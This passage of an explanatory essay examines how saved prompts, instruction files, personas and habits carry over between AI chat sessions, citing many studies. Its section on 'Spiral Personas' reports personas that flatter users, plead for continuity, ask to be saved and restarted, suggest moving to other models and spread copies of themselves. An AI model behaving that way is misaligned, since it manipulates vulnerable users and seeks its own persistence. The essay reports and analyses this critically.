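Companies also write standing instructions for their own products, called system prompts, which the model receives before the user's first message. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked or reconstructed and may be incomplete, but 31 were versions that Anthropic had published itself.

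Some of the text had moved between companies. Half of the five-word sequences in the prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding agent, and the sentence introducing the assistant was identical apart from its name. The figure for RooCode was 54%, which is less surprising because RooCode is an openly published offshoot of Cline.

The prompts also contained many details that go out of date, such as web addresses, dates and model names. One 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork had 922 of them, although many were repeats. It mentioned 15 different model names a total of 753 times.

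Many prompts also contained instructions that appeared to conflict. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contained instructions to be both brief and thorough, much like the tenant's revised rule. Another 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Patsakis and colleagues warn that the paired instructions may apply to different situations and so may not contradict each other.

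Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models are more reliable evidence of how prompts are revised. Across 12 releases, the company added or removed an average of 1,319 words each time, and the prompt grew by an average of 362 words. Companies that write system prompts have more time and expertise for this than the tenant does, but their prompts still get longer and go out of date.

### Model-written and human-written instructions compared

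Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the most direct comparison. Four coding agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The researchers tested each agent with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own. They also tried generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set of programming problems.

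The generated files lowered the success rate by 2% on the first set and 0.5% on SWE-bench, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was. The generated files also raised costs by 23% on the first set and 20% on SWE-bench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the average SWE-bench task cost $1.51 instead of $1.30. Having a stronger model write the file did not consistently improve results.

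The agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. So standing instructions can change what an assistant does without improving the result, and the assistant may follow a wrong guess in them as faithfully as a useful rule.

A smaller test found a similar result with more recent models. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave agents real tasks from three projects, with and without the project's file. Claude Code succeeded in 55.6% of attempts with the file and 53.3% without it, while Codex succeeded in 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one project, the file helped Claude work more efficiently because it included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the suite 2.44 times per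 attempt with the warning and 3.67 times without it.

Human-written guidance helps more when it explains how to do a particular kind of task. Programmers call such guidance a skill, which an agent can load when needed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three set-ups. When the agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

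Models can write better guidance through systematic optimisation. *Skill∞* (2026) tested an automatic method that starts from a generic skill and improves it for each task. On the SkillsBench tasks, agents using these optimised skills succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skill and 42.9% for skills that the model simply wrote for itself. We can't infer much from this about the tenant's revision, because an optimiser needs a measure of success and she offered only one complaint about curt answers.

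None of these experiments tested instructions that a model drafted from a conversation with the person who would use them. Such instructions could work better than an "/init" file, which mostly repeats what an agent can find in the code. The tenant's assistant can't find out that her windows are single-glazed unless someone tells it. She may also care more about tone and convenience than about what programming tests measure.

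### Do users check what they install?

The case for letting an assistant draft its own instructions is that the user stays in charge, since she asks for the text and can read, change or reject any line before installing it. Written guidance may also help. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied projects that had adopted coding agents before any other AI tool. Code complexity rose by 27% in projects with AI configuration files and 53% in those without. The researchers caution that better-organised teams might explain part of the gap.

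This case depends on people reading the draft, and nobody seems to have measured how many do. The nearest evidence is how often programmers edit the files after saving them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted these edits in company projects. *Agent READMEs* (2025), *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) give other counts, which vary widely.

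| Source | What it counted | Never changed after first being saved |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Instruction sets in popular, active projects | 18.2% |
| *Agent READMEs* | Claude Code instruction files | 33.0% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | 155 AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | 6,145 agent configuration files | 58.5% |
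| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files in company projects | 73.8% |

The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Zarzycki chose popular, active projects, where more people have reason to revisit a file. The company figure includes other kinds of configuration, such as saved commands. Half of the files in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* were also no more than about four months old, so their owners had had little time to change them.

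Somebody may have read an unchanged file carefully and found it correct, and the counts miss any edits made before the file was first saved. A later edit also doesn't show that anyone reread the rest of the file. Zarzycki found that teams edited files with traces of a generator about as often as other files (82.4% and 81.7%), so generated text doesn't seem especially neglected. But 24.5% of changes to instruction files carried an AI agent's mark, and Chakrabarti found that people seldom remove single rules, so later editing is a weak safeguard against a bad first guess. The tenant's best chance to catch a bad guess is before she installs the draft, while she still remembers why she asked for a shorter letter.

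## Assistant personas that users save and restart

The tenant pastes old text to get a letter written, but other people save text because they have grown fond of a character, or persona, that the assistant plays and want to talk to it again. The persona usually has a name, a way of speaking and some history with the user. The file a user keeps about it is carried text, and the wish to talk to it again is carried influence. Each strengthens the other, because the file brings the persona back, and talking to it again gives the user more reason to keep the file up to date.

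Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest account of users saving and restarting assistant personas.

### What Lopez found

Lopez read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. She read them herself in case an AI tool distorted the results. She found people posting on behalf of a persona that they said had "awakened" in ChatGPT. The personas wrote in similar ways and constantly brought up spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, so she called them Spiral Personas. She had recorded 115 cases when readers asked for numbers.

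She found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025 and only a trickle until the start of April, when cases multiplied. Nearly all began in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. She describes a typical course by month:

- In April, the user reports that a persona has awakened.
- In May, the user introduces it on Reddit, often with a long manifesto in the persona's voice, and calls the pair a "dyad".
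- In June, they start a project, such as spreading prompts, running a forum or campaigning for AI rights.
- By July, the assistant is writing almost everything the account posts.
- In August, OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, and many users drift back to their old interests.

The timing varied a good deal between users, and Lopez says she ordered the stages partly to make the story easier to follow.

Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March triggered the rise. Many users instead credited a 10 April update that extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats, but the rise had already begun. After 10 April, though, the memory feature may have restored some personas without the user's help. Cases in which the user moved a persona to another company's model are clearer, because ChatGPT's memory was not available there. Lopez found such moves fairly common, and the assistant often suggested them.

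### Seeds and spores

People in these communities save two kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to produce a similar persona for anyone who pastes it. A spore is a larger store of information about one persona, meant to let that persona resume. The tenant's surveyor prompt resembles a seed, and a handoff note resembles a spore. Users share guides that non-technical readers can follow to make spores, though most keep their own spores private.

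Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o and which these communities complained was less responsive. The seeds worked about half the time. This result is rough, because she tried so few and judged success by whether the persona had "the right sort of vibe". But she had no history with the personas or attachment to them, so when a seed worked, the text and the model were enough to produce the persona, unless her own account's memory contributed.

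A user who replied to her post had passed whole transcripts from model to model, then asked the assistant to condense its persona into a short "personality sigil" to save space. New chats that opened with the sigil reportedly produced the same persona in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tended to fall out of character. The user began doing this around the start of a months-long episode that they later agreed closely fitted the symptoms of mania, so the report is better evidence of how convincing the restored personas felt than of how closely they matched the original.

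### Why a short text is enough

A sigil of a few lines can't contain a personality, but it doesn't have to if the model can already play the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, argues that a language model learns to imitate a vast range of characters when it first trains on human writing. Later training refines one of these, the helpful assistant, but the others remain in the weights. The text in the context window influences which character the model plays.

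Getting a model to adopt a persona can take very little text. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They never trained it on an example of Pangolin doing so, but when they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The instruction contained only the name, because the information about German was already stored in the model's weights.

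Probability makes the division of labour clearer. If *c* stands for a character, the chance of a given reply is

P(reply | text) = Σ P(*c* | text) × P(reply | *c*, text)

with the sum running over all the characters the model could play. A seed can work almost entirely through the first factor, by making one character much more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mystical persona would appear in one chat in 1,000, and that the seed's wording is 10,000 times as likely in a text with such a persona as in one without. The odds go from 1 to 999 up to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%. What the persona then writes about spirals comes from the second factor, and the seed need not mention spirals at all. Picking one character out of a million takes only about twenty yes-or-no answers.

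Two replies to Lopez describe tests that fit this account. One reader took prose from a program that generates random New Age text and gave it to the models Qwen3 and o3. Both answered in the same mystical style, although nobody had saved a persona in the text. A word-by-word scramble of two esoteric books had no such effect, so the text probably has to be somewhat coherent. Another reader wrote a new seed imitating those in the post, saved it in Claude's preferences and typed "000". A persona appeared, and it could not have been anyone's old companion returning. Both readers made only a handful of attempts.

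The saved file may therefore not contain what it seems to preserve. Suppose the tenant's surveyor is now called Gladys and often grumbles about cheap plaster. The tenant saves "You are Gladys, a gruff old surveyor with no patience for bad builders" and pastes it into another company's assistant. The new Gladys also grumbles about plaster, although the saved sentence doesn't mention it, and the tenant is delighted that she seems unchanged. A stranger who pasted the same sentence might well get the same complaint, because gruff surveyors in the model's training text complain about plaster. The sentence also doesn't record what Gladys thought of the damp patch, so if the tenant asks, the model will have to say it doesn't know or invent an answer.

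The file has to contain names, shared jokes and past events, because a model could not learn them from training on other people's writing. These arbitrary details are also the best test of whether anything carried over. If, as Lopez found, users who had never met raised personas that wrote alike, then a resemblance between one user's old persona and her new one is weak evidence that the file preserved the old one.

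Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. A seed may work only half the time. According to Lopez, GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced Spiral Personas without anyone trying to get one.

### Moving companions off GPT-4o

Many GPT-4o users, by contrast, kept their text but lost access to the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Over 21,000 people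 signed a petition to save the model, according to the business magazine Entrepreneur.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that existing conversations continue on newer models by default. A user could therefore open an old chat, with all her companion's messages still there, and get the next reply from a different model. Many people did not see this as the same companion. *The GPT-4o Shock (2025)*, which collected reactions to the first removal, includes a Japanese user who had thought of the old model as "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) recounts a similar reaction in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and its users took the change as their companion's death.

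For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and had a language model sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 30.6% cited its style or the quality of its replies, and 28.2% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 11.4% cited personalised support or a shared history, which a file can save most easily. The most common reason, at 36.7%, was trust or an ongoing relationship, which could depend on either the model or the shared history.

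Alternatives and migration were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify. We can't infer from this how many people moved to an alternative, because the hashtag was part of a campaign to keep the model, and anyone who had settled in elsewhere had less reason to use it.

Some users did move their companions, most often to Claude. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) describes a user whose companion, Rowan, vanished in August while she was typing to him. OpenAI later restored GPT-4o, but she moved him to Claude rather than wait for the next removal. She then advised others on how to "capture" a companion and "save who you are together". Although Rowan's replies now came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and a third company's software produced his speech, which reached her through the messaging app Telegram, she insisted that "it's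 HIS voice".

Very little of the original system was left, apart from whatever text she had brought over. She also knew what Rowan was supposed to sound like. A user in her position can reject a reply that seems wrong, add a line to the file and try again until the persona fits. Some of the resemblance that seems to come from the file then comes from her memory, and she may not notice how much. The arrangement was temporary in any case, since Anthropic had promised only not to retire Opus 4.5 before 24 November 2026.

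Other users tried to keep the old weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that they set up their own copies through OpenAI's service for developers, where GPT-4o was still available. According to Wu, on 17 February the company withdrew the developers' version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024, before the March update that Lopez suspects. People who built on it got a model that was still called GPT-4o but had the wrong character, or at least an earlier one.

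### Are the personas parasites?

Lopez argues that many of these personas are parasitic, meaning that they harm the user and also get the user to do things that produce more personas. A persona doesn't have to intend either effect. Her evidence is that people's earlier interests disappeared from their accounts, that they began spreading seeds, and that most of them didn't seem likely to start such a project on their own. She also considers that the personas might be friends to their users or an early attempt at something hostile, and she doesn't treat these possibilities as mutually exclusive. Her best guess is that nobody planned the parasitism and that most of the personas aren't malicious.

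A reader known as nostalgebraist objected that this leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thought a sentient being was in trouble, and that posting its words would help, might well post them out of misguided altruism. The reader compared calling this infection to describing Christianity as an unusual kind of text that gets people to build churches. Lopez answered that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and eager to share it. She added that the personas flatter people into feeling important, although another reader thought they reinforced a sense of importance people already had.

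Lopez is right that a kind motive doesn't make the result harmless. But nostalgebraist's point explains more about how the text travels, because a persona restarts only when someone has a reason to paste it. Lopez's account of recovery supports this. Users recovered for various reasons, most often because the assistant told them too blatant a lie. They still had the seeds and spores on their computers, but their beliefs had changed. If the persona is a parasite, it is a vulnerable one, because it depends on its host's opinion of it.

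The personas' writing is full of pleas for continuity, but these don't settle the matter. Lopez noticed how often the personas used the word "ache" for the end of a chat. She takes this seriously as a possible sign of experience, but isn't confident that their statements can be taken at face value. Alternatively, the model may be writing what stories about awakened machines lead it to expect. Marks and colleagues, for example, made Claude Opus 4 begin its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and it continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example of a dangerous AI goal, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded the model for wanting them. The model had supplied a goal that suited the character. Similarly, a lonely persona in a mystical chat will ask to be saved because the request suits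 the character, whether or not anything in the model wants to be saved.

The request can still work. If a user reads "keep this file so that I can return" and keeps the file, the later session changes just as much as if the plea had been sincere. Nor does the spread of seeds require a plan. Text that tells people to copy it gets copied more often than text that doesn't, as chain letters showed long before computers. (Whether training could reward a model for such requests is a separate matter.)

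*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that follows up Lopez's post, builds on this idea. It treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as only a symptom, so a gentle and well-meaning persona could belong to a pattern that does a lot of harm. It predicts that a persona in a long private relationship will do less harm than one that spreads through public posts, because the private one needs a user who can function. It also predicts that by late 2026 the patterns will have split into distinct strains that spread in different ways. According to the essay, if the phenomenon still looks uniform then, that would be evidence against the theory. The essay also notes that the comparison with biology is limited, because texts mix more freely than genes, companies replace the models every few months, and people control the environment in which all this happens. Testing the theory properly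 would require a new survey to compare with Lopez's 115 cases.

Those cases are a poor sample for judging how people usually get on with a persona. Lopez could find only users who posted in public, and constant posting was part of the pattern she was looking for. She would have missed anyone who occasionally reopens a saved companion and tells nobody. People who post publicly may also have a commercial reason to be dramatic. PC Gamer reported that most of the people it found discussing their AI partners were also promoting books, paid subscriptions or other products.

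Lopez estimates, without much confidence, that there are 2,000 to 10,000 cases in all, or between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's about 800 million users. One reader argued that the true number could exceed a million, because most people never post anything. Whether that is plausible depends on how often the personas lead people to post who otherwise wouldn't, which nobody has measured. Lopez had few full transcripts, so for most cases she couldn't tell how much the user had prompted the persona before it appeared in public.

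She is fairly open about these problems. She calls psychosis the exception and many of the cases benign, and says outcomes range from preventing a suicide to causing one. When a reader challenged her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she agreed that she had probably overstated it and changed the post to say that most cases "seem parasitic in nature to me". Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that she told Rolling Stone she rejects the word "cult" because the AI systems aren't coordinating and the people are organising themselves.

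## How early sessions set the way people ask

Most people don't keep a file between sessions, as someone who restarts a persona does, but they still pick up a way of asking. Suppose the tenant's first message about the damp patch rambled, and the answer was long and full of building terms. In her next chat she added "short, in plain words" and got an answer she could use. A month later she types those words after every request, whether she's asking about damp, a recipe or her niece's homework. She has saved nothing and may not remember where the phrase came from.

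Her habit carries a little of that early session into later ones. She repeats a form of request that once worked, drops one that failed, and brings the resulting way of asking to each new chat. The model receives it much as it would receive a saved prompt, but she can't open and edit a habit as she could a prompt in her notes app.

### How quickly phrasing settles

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for such habits in 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users. The logs cover April 2023 to May 2024 and come from WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to share the chats. The researchers told users apart by their anonymised internet addresses and left out anyone with three or fewer sessions. They read only the opening message of each session, because later messages depend on what the assistant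 has written. Most of their results concern 2,032 "core" users, who had at least ten sessions and were active over at least 15 days.

To study how people ask, the researchers had to separate the wording of a request from the task. They used a version of the logs that splits each opening message into the task, any background or pasted material, any role the model should play, and the remainder, which is the user's phrasing. In "Please, write a poem about my cat", the phrasing is "Please" and the task is everything after the comma. A separate program turned each part into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two phrasings, which is zero if they are identical.

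The distance between a user's phrasing and her most recent earlier phrasings fell as her sessions went on. When the researchers shuffled each user's sessions into a random order, the decline nearly disappeared. Both versions contained the same users and messages, so the decline must reflect a change over the course of the sessions.

They also counted how many different kinds of task and phrasing each core user had tried. After *i* sessions, the averages were close to

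tasks ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

phrasings ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

By these formulas, a typical core user has tried about four kinds of task and two phrasings after five sessions, and about 14 kinds of task but only three or four phrasings after 20. The exact counts depend on how different two phrasings must be to count as separate, but the number of phrasings levelled off at every threshold the researchers tried.

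In one user's seven sessions, for example, the first two requests opened with "please" and the third with "i need". After that, the user just listed what they wanted. The last three requests, on different subjects, all included "simple words" and a word limit, much like the tenant's phrase.

Users didn't all settle on the same phrasing. The average distance between two different users stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's successive phrasings was between 0.08 and 0.11. If one way of asking had clearly worked better with GPT-3.5, and people had noticed, their phrasings should have become more similar.

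People also vary their phrasing by task. A user's phrasing differed most from her norm when she wanted emotional support or company, and the difference was nearly twice as large as in random groups of her sessions. People may therefore have separate habits for different occasions, such as asking for code and talking about a bad day.

### Early words that keep coming back

Zhu and colleagues then checked whether words from a user's first five sessions returned later. They picked 13 common markers of style, such as "please" and "can you", and compared core users who had used each one early with those who hadn't. Each marker was later between 5.7 and 49.4 times as common among those who had used it early. The table gives some examples, along with the letter "b", which the researchers included as a marker with no particular meaning.

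| Marker | Share of later openings, if used early | Share of later openings, if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 21% | 0.42% | 49.4 |
| "act" (as in "act as a teacher") | 17% | 0.41% | 39.8 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| the letter "b" | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

Fixed differences between people could produce these ratios even if early sessions did not shape later ones. For example, one user in ten might write "please" in 30% of opening messages while everyone else writes it in 1%, and nobody ever changes. Users who wrote it at least once in their first five sessions would then use it in about 20% of later ones, and the others in about 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 13.

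Zhu and colleagues saw this problem and tried to correct for it with a regression that gives each user *u* her own general tendency to use a word. If *p* is the chance that the word appears in her session number *k*, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × Early + β₂ × *k* + *b*ᵤ

where Early is 1 if she used the word in her first five sessions and 0 otherwise, and *b*ᵤ is her general tendency. Early use still had a large effect. It multiplied the odds of later use by 79 for "please" and by 109 for "help", compared with 2.4 for the letter "b". The researchers conclude that differences between users can't be the whole explanation.

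However, the regression doesn't establish that. It is valid only if a user's general tendency to write "please" is unrelated to whether she used the word early, but people who always write it are the most likely to do so in their first five sessions. The estimated effect of those sessions will therefore include much of that general tendency. The shuffling test is better evidence, because fixed traits alone can't explain why the order of the sessions matters. It shows that phrasing settles but doesn't identify the cause.

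Among users with more than four sessions, those whose first four phrasings varied more tended to use the assistant on more days afterwards. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between those phrasings was associated with about 5.6% more days of later use. Trying different phrasings may have helped people discover what the assistant could do. Or people with many uses for an assistant may vary their requests from the start and also have more reason to return.

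### Habits people brought with them

Zhu and colleagues say that their data support no conclusion about causes. The logs contain no ratings, so nobody can tell which requests users thought had worked. A habit may also form without a success. The researchers point out that a chatbot gives some plausible reply to almost anything, so a poorly phrased request seldom fails in a way the user would notice. Someone who gets a mediocre summary may assume the model can't do better and keep asking the same way.

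A person probably picked up much of her phrasing before her first chat. She may greet the assistant because she greets people in emails, or type only three words because she is used to search engines. WildChat also opened months after ChatGPT did, so a user's first session in the logs may not have been her first with a chatbot. An experienced user whose internet address changed would also appear in the logs as a new one.

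Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, provide stronger evidence that users brought their habits with them. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, identifying them by account logins and cookies, which are more reliable than internet addresses. The most active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work from their first conversations onward. Individual users' messages became only 6 to 10% more complex over time, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the differences are "more inherent than learned".

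But their study would have missed the changes that interested Zhu and colleagues. It measured broad features, such as sentence length and type of task, and compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. For someone active on 28 days, the first quarter is seven active days, so a phrasing that takes five sessions to settle would have settled before the quarter ended. The two studies are therefore compatible. People may arrive with most of their habits and settle a few remaining details in the first few chats.

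Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. Some of WildChat's traffic consists of near-identical requests that appear to come from a program. Most of these requests came after the period Zhu and colleagues studied, but any that remained in their sample would exaggerate the effect, because a script repeats its wording.

Prompts have changed since those logs ended. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared 661 task requests from 2023 with 675 from 2025. The share that stated the action outright, as in "summarize this article", fell by 14.9 percentage points to 48.0%. In the rest, users left the action implied, for example by writing "here is the song" when they wanted a translation like the last one. Longer conversations explain part of the shift, according to the paper, and the change was smaller in opening messages,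 which have no earlier exchange to rely on. Individual users may not have changed their habits. On Copilot, the population-level change came mainly from newcomers writing differently from earlier users.

### When the model changes

If habits come partly from a model's answers, a new model should disrupt them. WildChat added GPT-4 in October 2023 through a separate interface that looked the same, and 246 users had more than three sessions with each model. Zhu and colleagues found that each user's last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were nearly identical. Their first few with GPT-4 typically differed from those by a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as the distance between a new user's early attempts. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration.

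But the users chose when to switch. Someone might have tried GPT-4 because she had a new kind of task, and people phrase different tasks differently. The comparison also shows only that users' wording differed from their old habit. To show exploration, the researchers would have needed to compare the GPT-4 phrasings with one another.

An experiment with image generators avoids the first problem. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to a model. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which they had. They got at least ten attempts within 25 minutes and knew that the model handled each prompt independently. Each attempt was in effect a stateless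 session, and only the participant could carry anything from one to the next. The screen helped by still showing their earlier prompts and images.

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened over successive attempts. The DALL-E 3 users also reused and refined more of their earlier wording. Because people were randomly assigned to a model, the difference in the images they got back must have caused the difference in how they wrote prompts.

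The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 users had achieved, and the rest came from those users' better-adapted prompts. The adapted prompts brought no significant benefit when run on DALL-E 2. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the newer model, often by adding details the user hadn't asked for. So a way of asking can suit one model and not help on another, and a user who carries it over may not find out.

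Jahani and colleagues followed people for less than half an hour as they worked for a bonus. The tenant has no target image and no bonus, so she has less reason to experiment.

### Telling learned habits from old ones

A similar experiment with a chat assistant could show how much of a user's habit of phrasing comes from the assistant's answers. Researchers would record each new user's first request and assign her at random to one of three versions of the same assistant. The first would answer bare instructions fully and respond to chatty requests with a vague paragraph. The second would do the reverse. In the third, the quality of the answer would not depend on the phrasing.

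After five sessions over two weeks, everyone would switch to the same ordinary assistant, with memory off, and bring new tasks. Suppose 30% of people in every group opened with a bare instruction at the start, and in the later sessions 50% of the first group and 25% of the second did. The earlier answers would have caused the gap of 25 percentage points, because random assignment spreads people's existing habits evenly across the groups. The third group would measure how far people carry on as they began. A follow-up some weeks later would test whether the gap lasts.

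The design doesn't need people without chatbot habits, who would be hard to find, as Zhu and colleagues warn. Its main weakness is that real assistants don't penalize a phrasing so sharply. A large gap would show that answers can train users to ask differently, but it would be weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use. A second version could use two unmodified commercial assistants, where the effect would be smaller but more realistic.

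### Picking up the model's words

People also pick up single words from an assistant. Suppose that on Monday the assistant calls the white crust on the tenant's wall "efflorescence". If she uses that word in a new chat on Friday, the assistant may give her a more technical answer than if she had written "white powdery stuff".

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested this kind of uptake directly in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since expanded). They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each person. When participants described the pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of sums and visual puzzles, they described new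 pictures with no chatbot present and still used its word 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is the best evidence that an assistant can change how a person expresses herself after the chat ends. But the chat had ended only minutes before, and either word would have worked equally well. A person might return to "cup" by the next morning.

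To study longer periods, the researchers analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk. ChatGPT's early models were known for overusing "delve". In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of episodes containing the word was about 44% higher than the researchers estimate it would otherwise have been. It later dropped to 15% below that estimate, after the word had become a familiar sign of AI writing and newer models had stopped overusing it. The use of other words common in ChatGPT's writing, including "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of unscripted speech, also found that many AI-associated words had become more common, but "delve" showed no significant rise. It raises the possibility that the models amplified words that were already spreading. Podcasts can't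 show whether a given speaker got a word from a chatbot, a colleague or another podcast.

Within a chat, the assistant copies the user's words more than the user copies the assistant's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) reports how much more likely each side was to use a common noun when the other had just used it. In English WildChat conversations, the increase was 14.1 percentage points for users and 44.2 for ChatGPT. In two collections of conversations between people, it ranged from 10.3 to 13.2 points, so users seem to copy a chatbot about as much as people copy one another. Some of the overlap probably comes from both sides staying on the same topic.

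ChatGPT tends to echo its users' words, which makes carry-over between sessions harder to detect in transcripts. If the tenant calls the patch "the blotch", the assistant will probably call it that too. If "blotch" then appeared in Monday's answer and again in Friday's question, she would seem to have picked it up from the assistant, although she had used it first. The echo might still strengthen her habit by making the word seem normal, but no study cited here has tested that.

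### When the assistant suggests the next question

Sometimes the assistant writes the user's next request. Search engines did something similar before chatbots. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) describes the "People Also Ask" box in Google and Bing, where clicking a suggested question reveals an answer and can bring up related suggestions. A user can end up several questions away from her original one without typing anything.

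Chat assistants can offer suggestions in the user's own voice. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on shopping assistants, includes a prompt for generating three short, clickable follow-ups from the user's perspective. These should narrow the user's aim if it is clear but broad, or broaden it to complementary or alternative things if it is specific. After the tenant asks about one particular dehumidifier, she might see "Which humidity monitor should I buy with it?" and could send that question as her own with one click.

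How much such suggestions can influence people's questions depends on what they would have asked anyway. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) reports that, for a business assistant made by Adobe, over 35% of users' questions were unrelated to anything earlier in the session, 30% expanded on what had come before, and 11% followed up on the assistant's answer. So the previous exchange often leads to the next question, but these figures don't measure how often a suggestion changes what someone asks.

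A suggestion carries over between sessions when the user takes it up in a later chat, rather than clicking it in the same one. If Monday's answer had ended by offering to draft a letter to the landlord, the tenant might have ignored the offer, thought about it overnight and asked for the letter in a new chat on Tuesday. She might also copy the style of the suggestions when she next writes her own request. Zhu and colleagues want designers to encourage something like this by showing new users several ways to ask before their habits settle.

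Suggested questions make users' phrasing harder to study, because a log may record a clicked suggestion as the user's own words. If a product shows sample questions on an empty screen, some of the apparent habits in users' opening messages will come from the company's wording. The company could find out how many by hiding the suggestions from a random half of new users for a month, then hiding them from everyone and comparing what the two groups type.

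## Beliefs taken from an assistant and the questions they lead to

An assistant can also change what a user asks about by giving her a belief that her next question takes for granted. The tenant asked for a dehumidifier on Friday because the assistant had diagnosed condensation on Monday, and in the new session it recommended a suitable machine. This looked to her like a second opinion in favour of condensation, and the following week she asked how long a dehumidifier takes to dry out a wall.

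The answer wasn't much of a second opinion, because her question already assumed the cause. A neutral question would have been better, but the same model tends to make the same mistake twice.

For a belief to pass from one session to another through a user, she has to accept what the assistant tells her and still believe it when she returns. Her next question has to depend on that belief, and the assistant has to accept it in the new session. Researchers have tested most of these steps, usually in separate experiments, but they have done much less work on how a new belief changes the questions people ask.

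### What people accept

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Talking with the AI moved their ratings about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. No group of human persuaders did as well, although one included four world debating champions.

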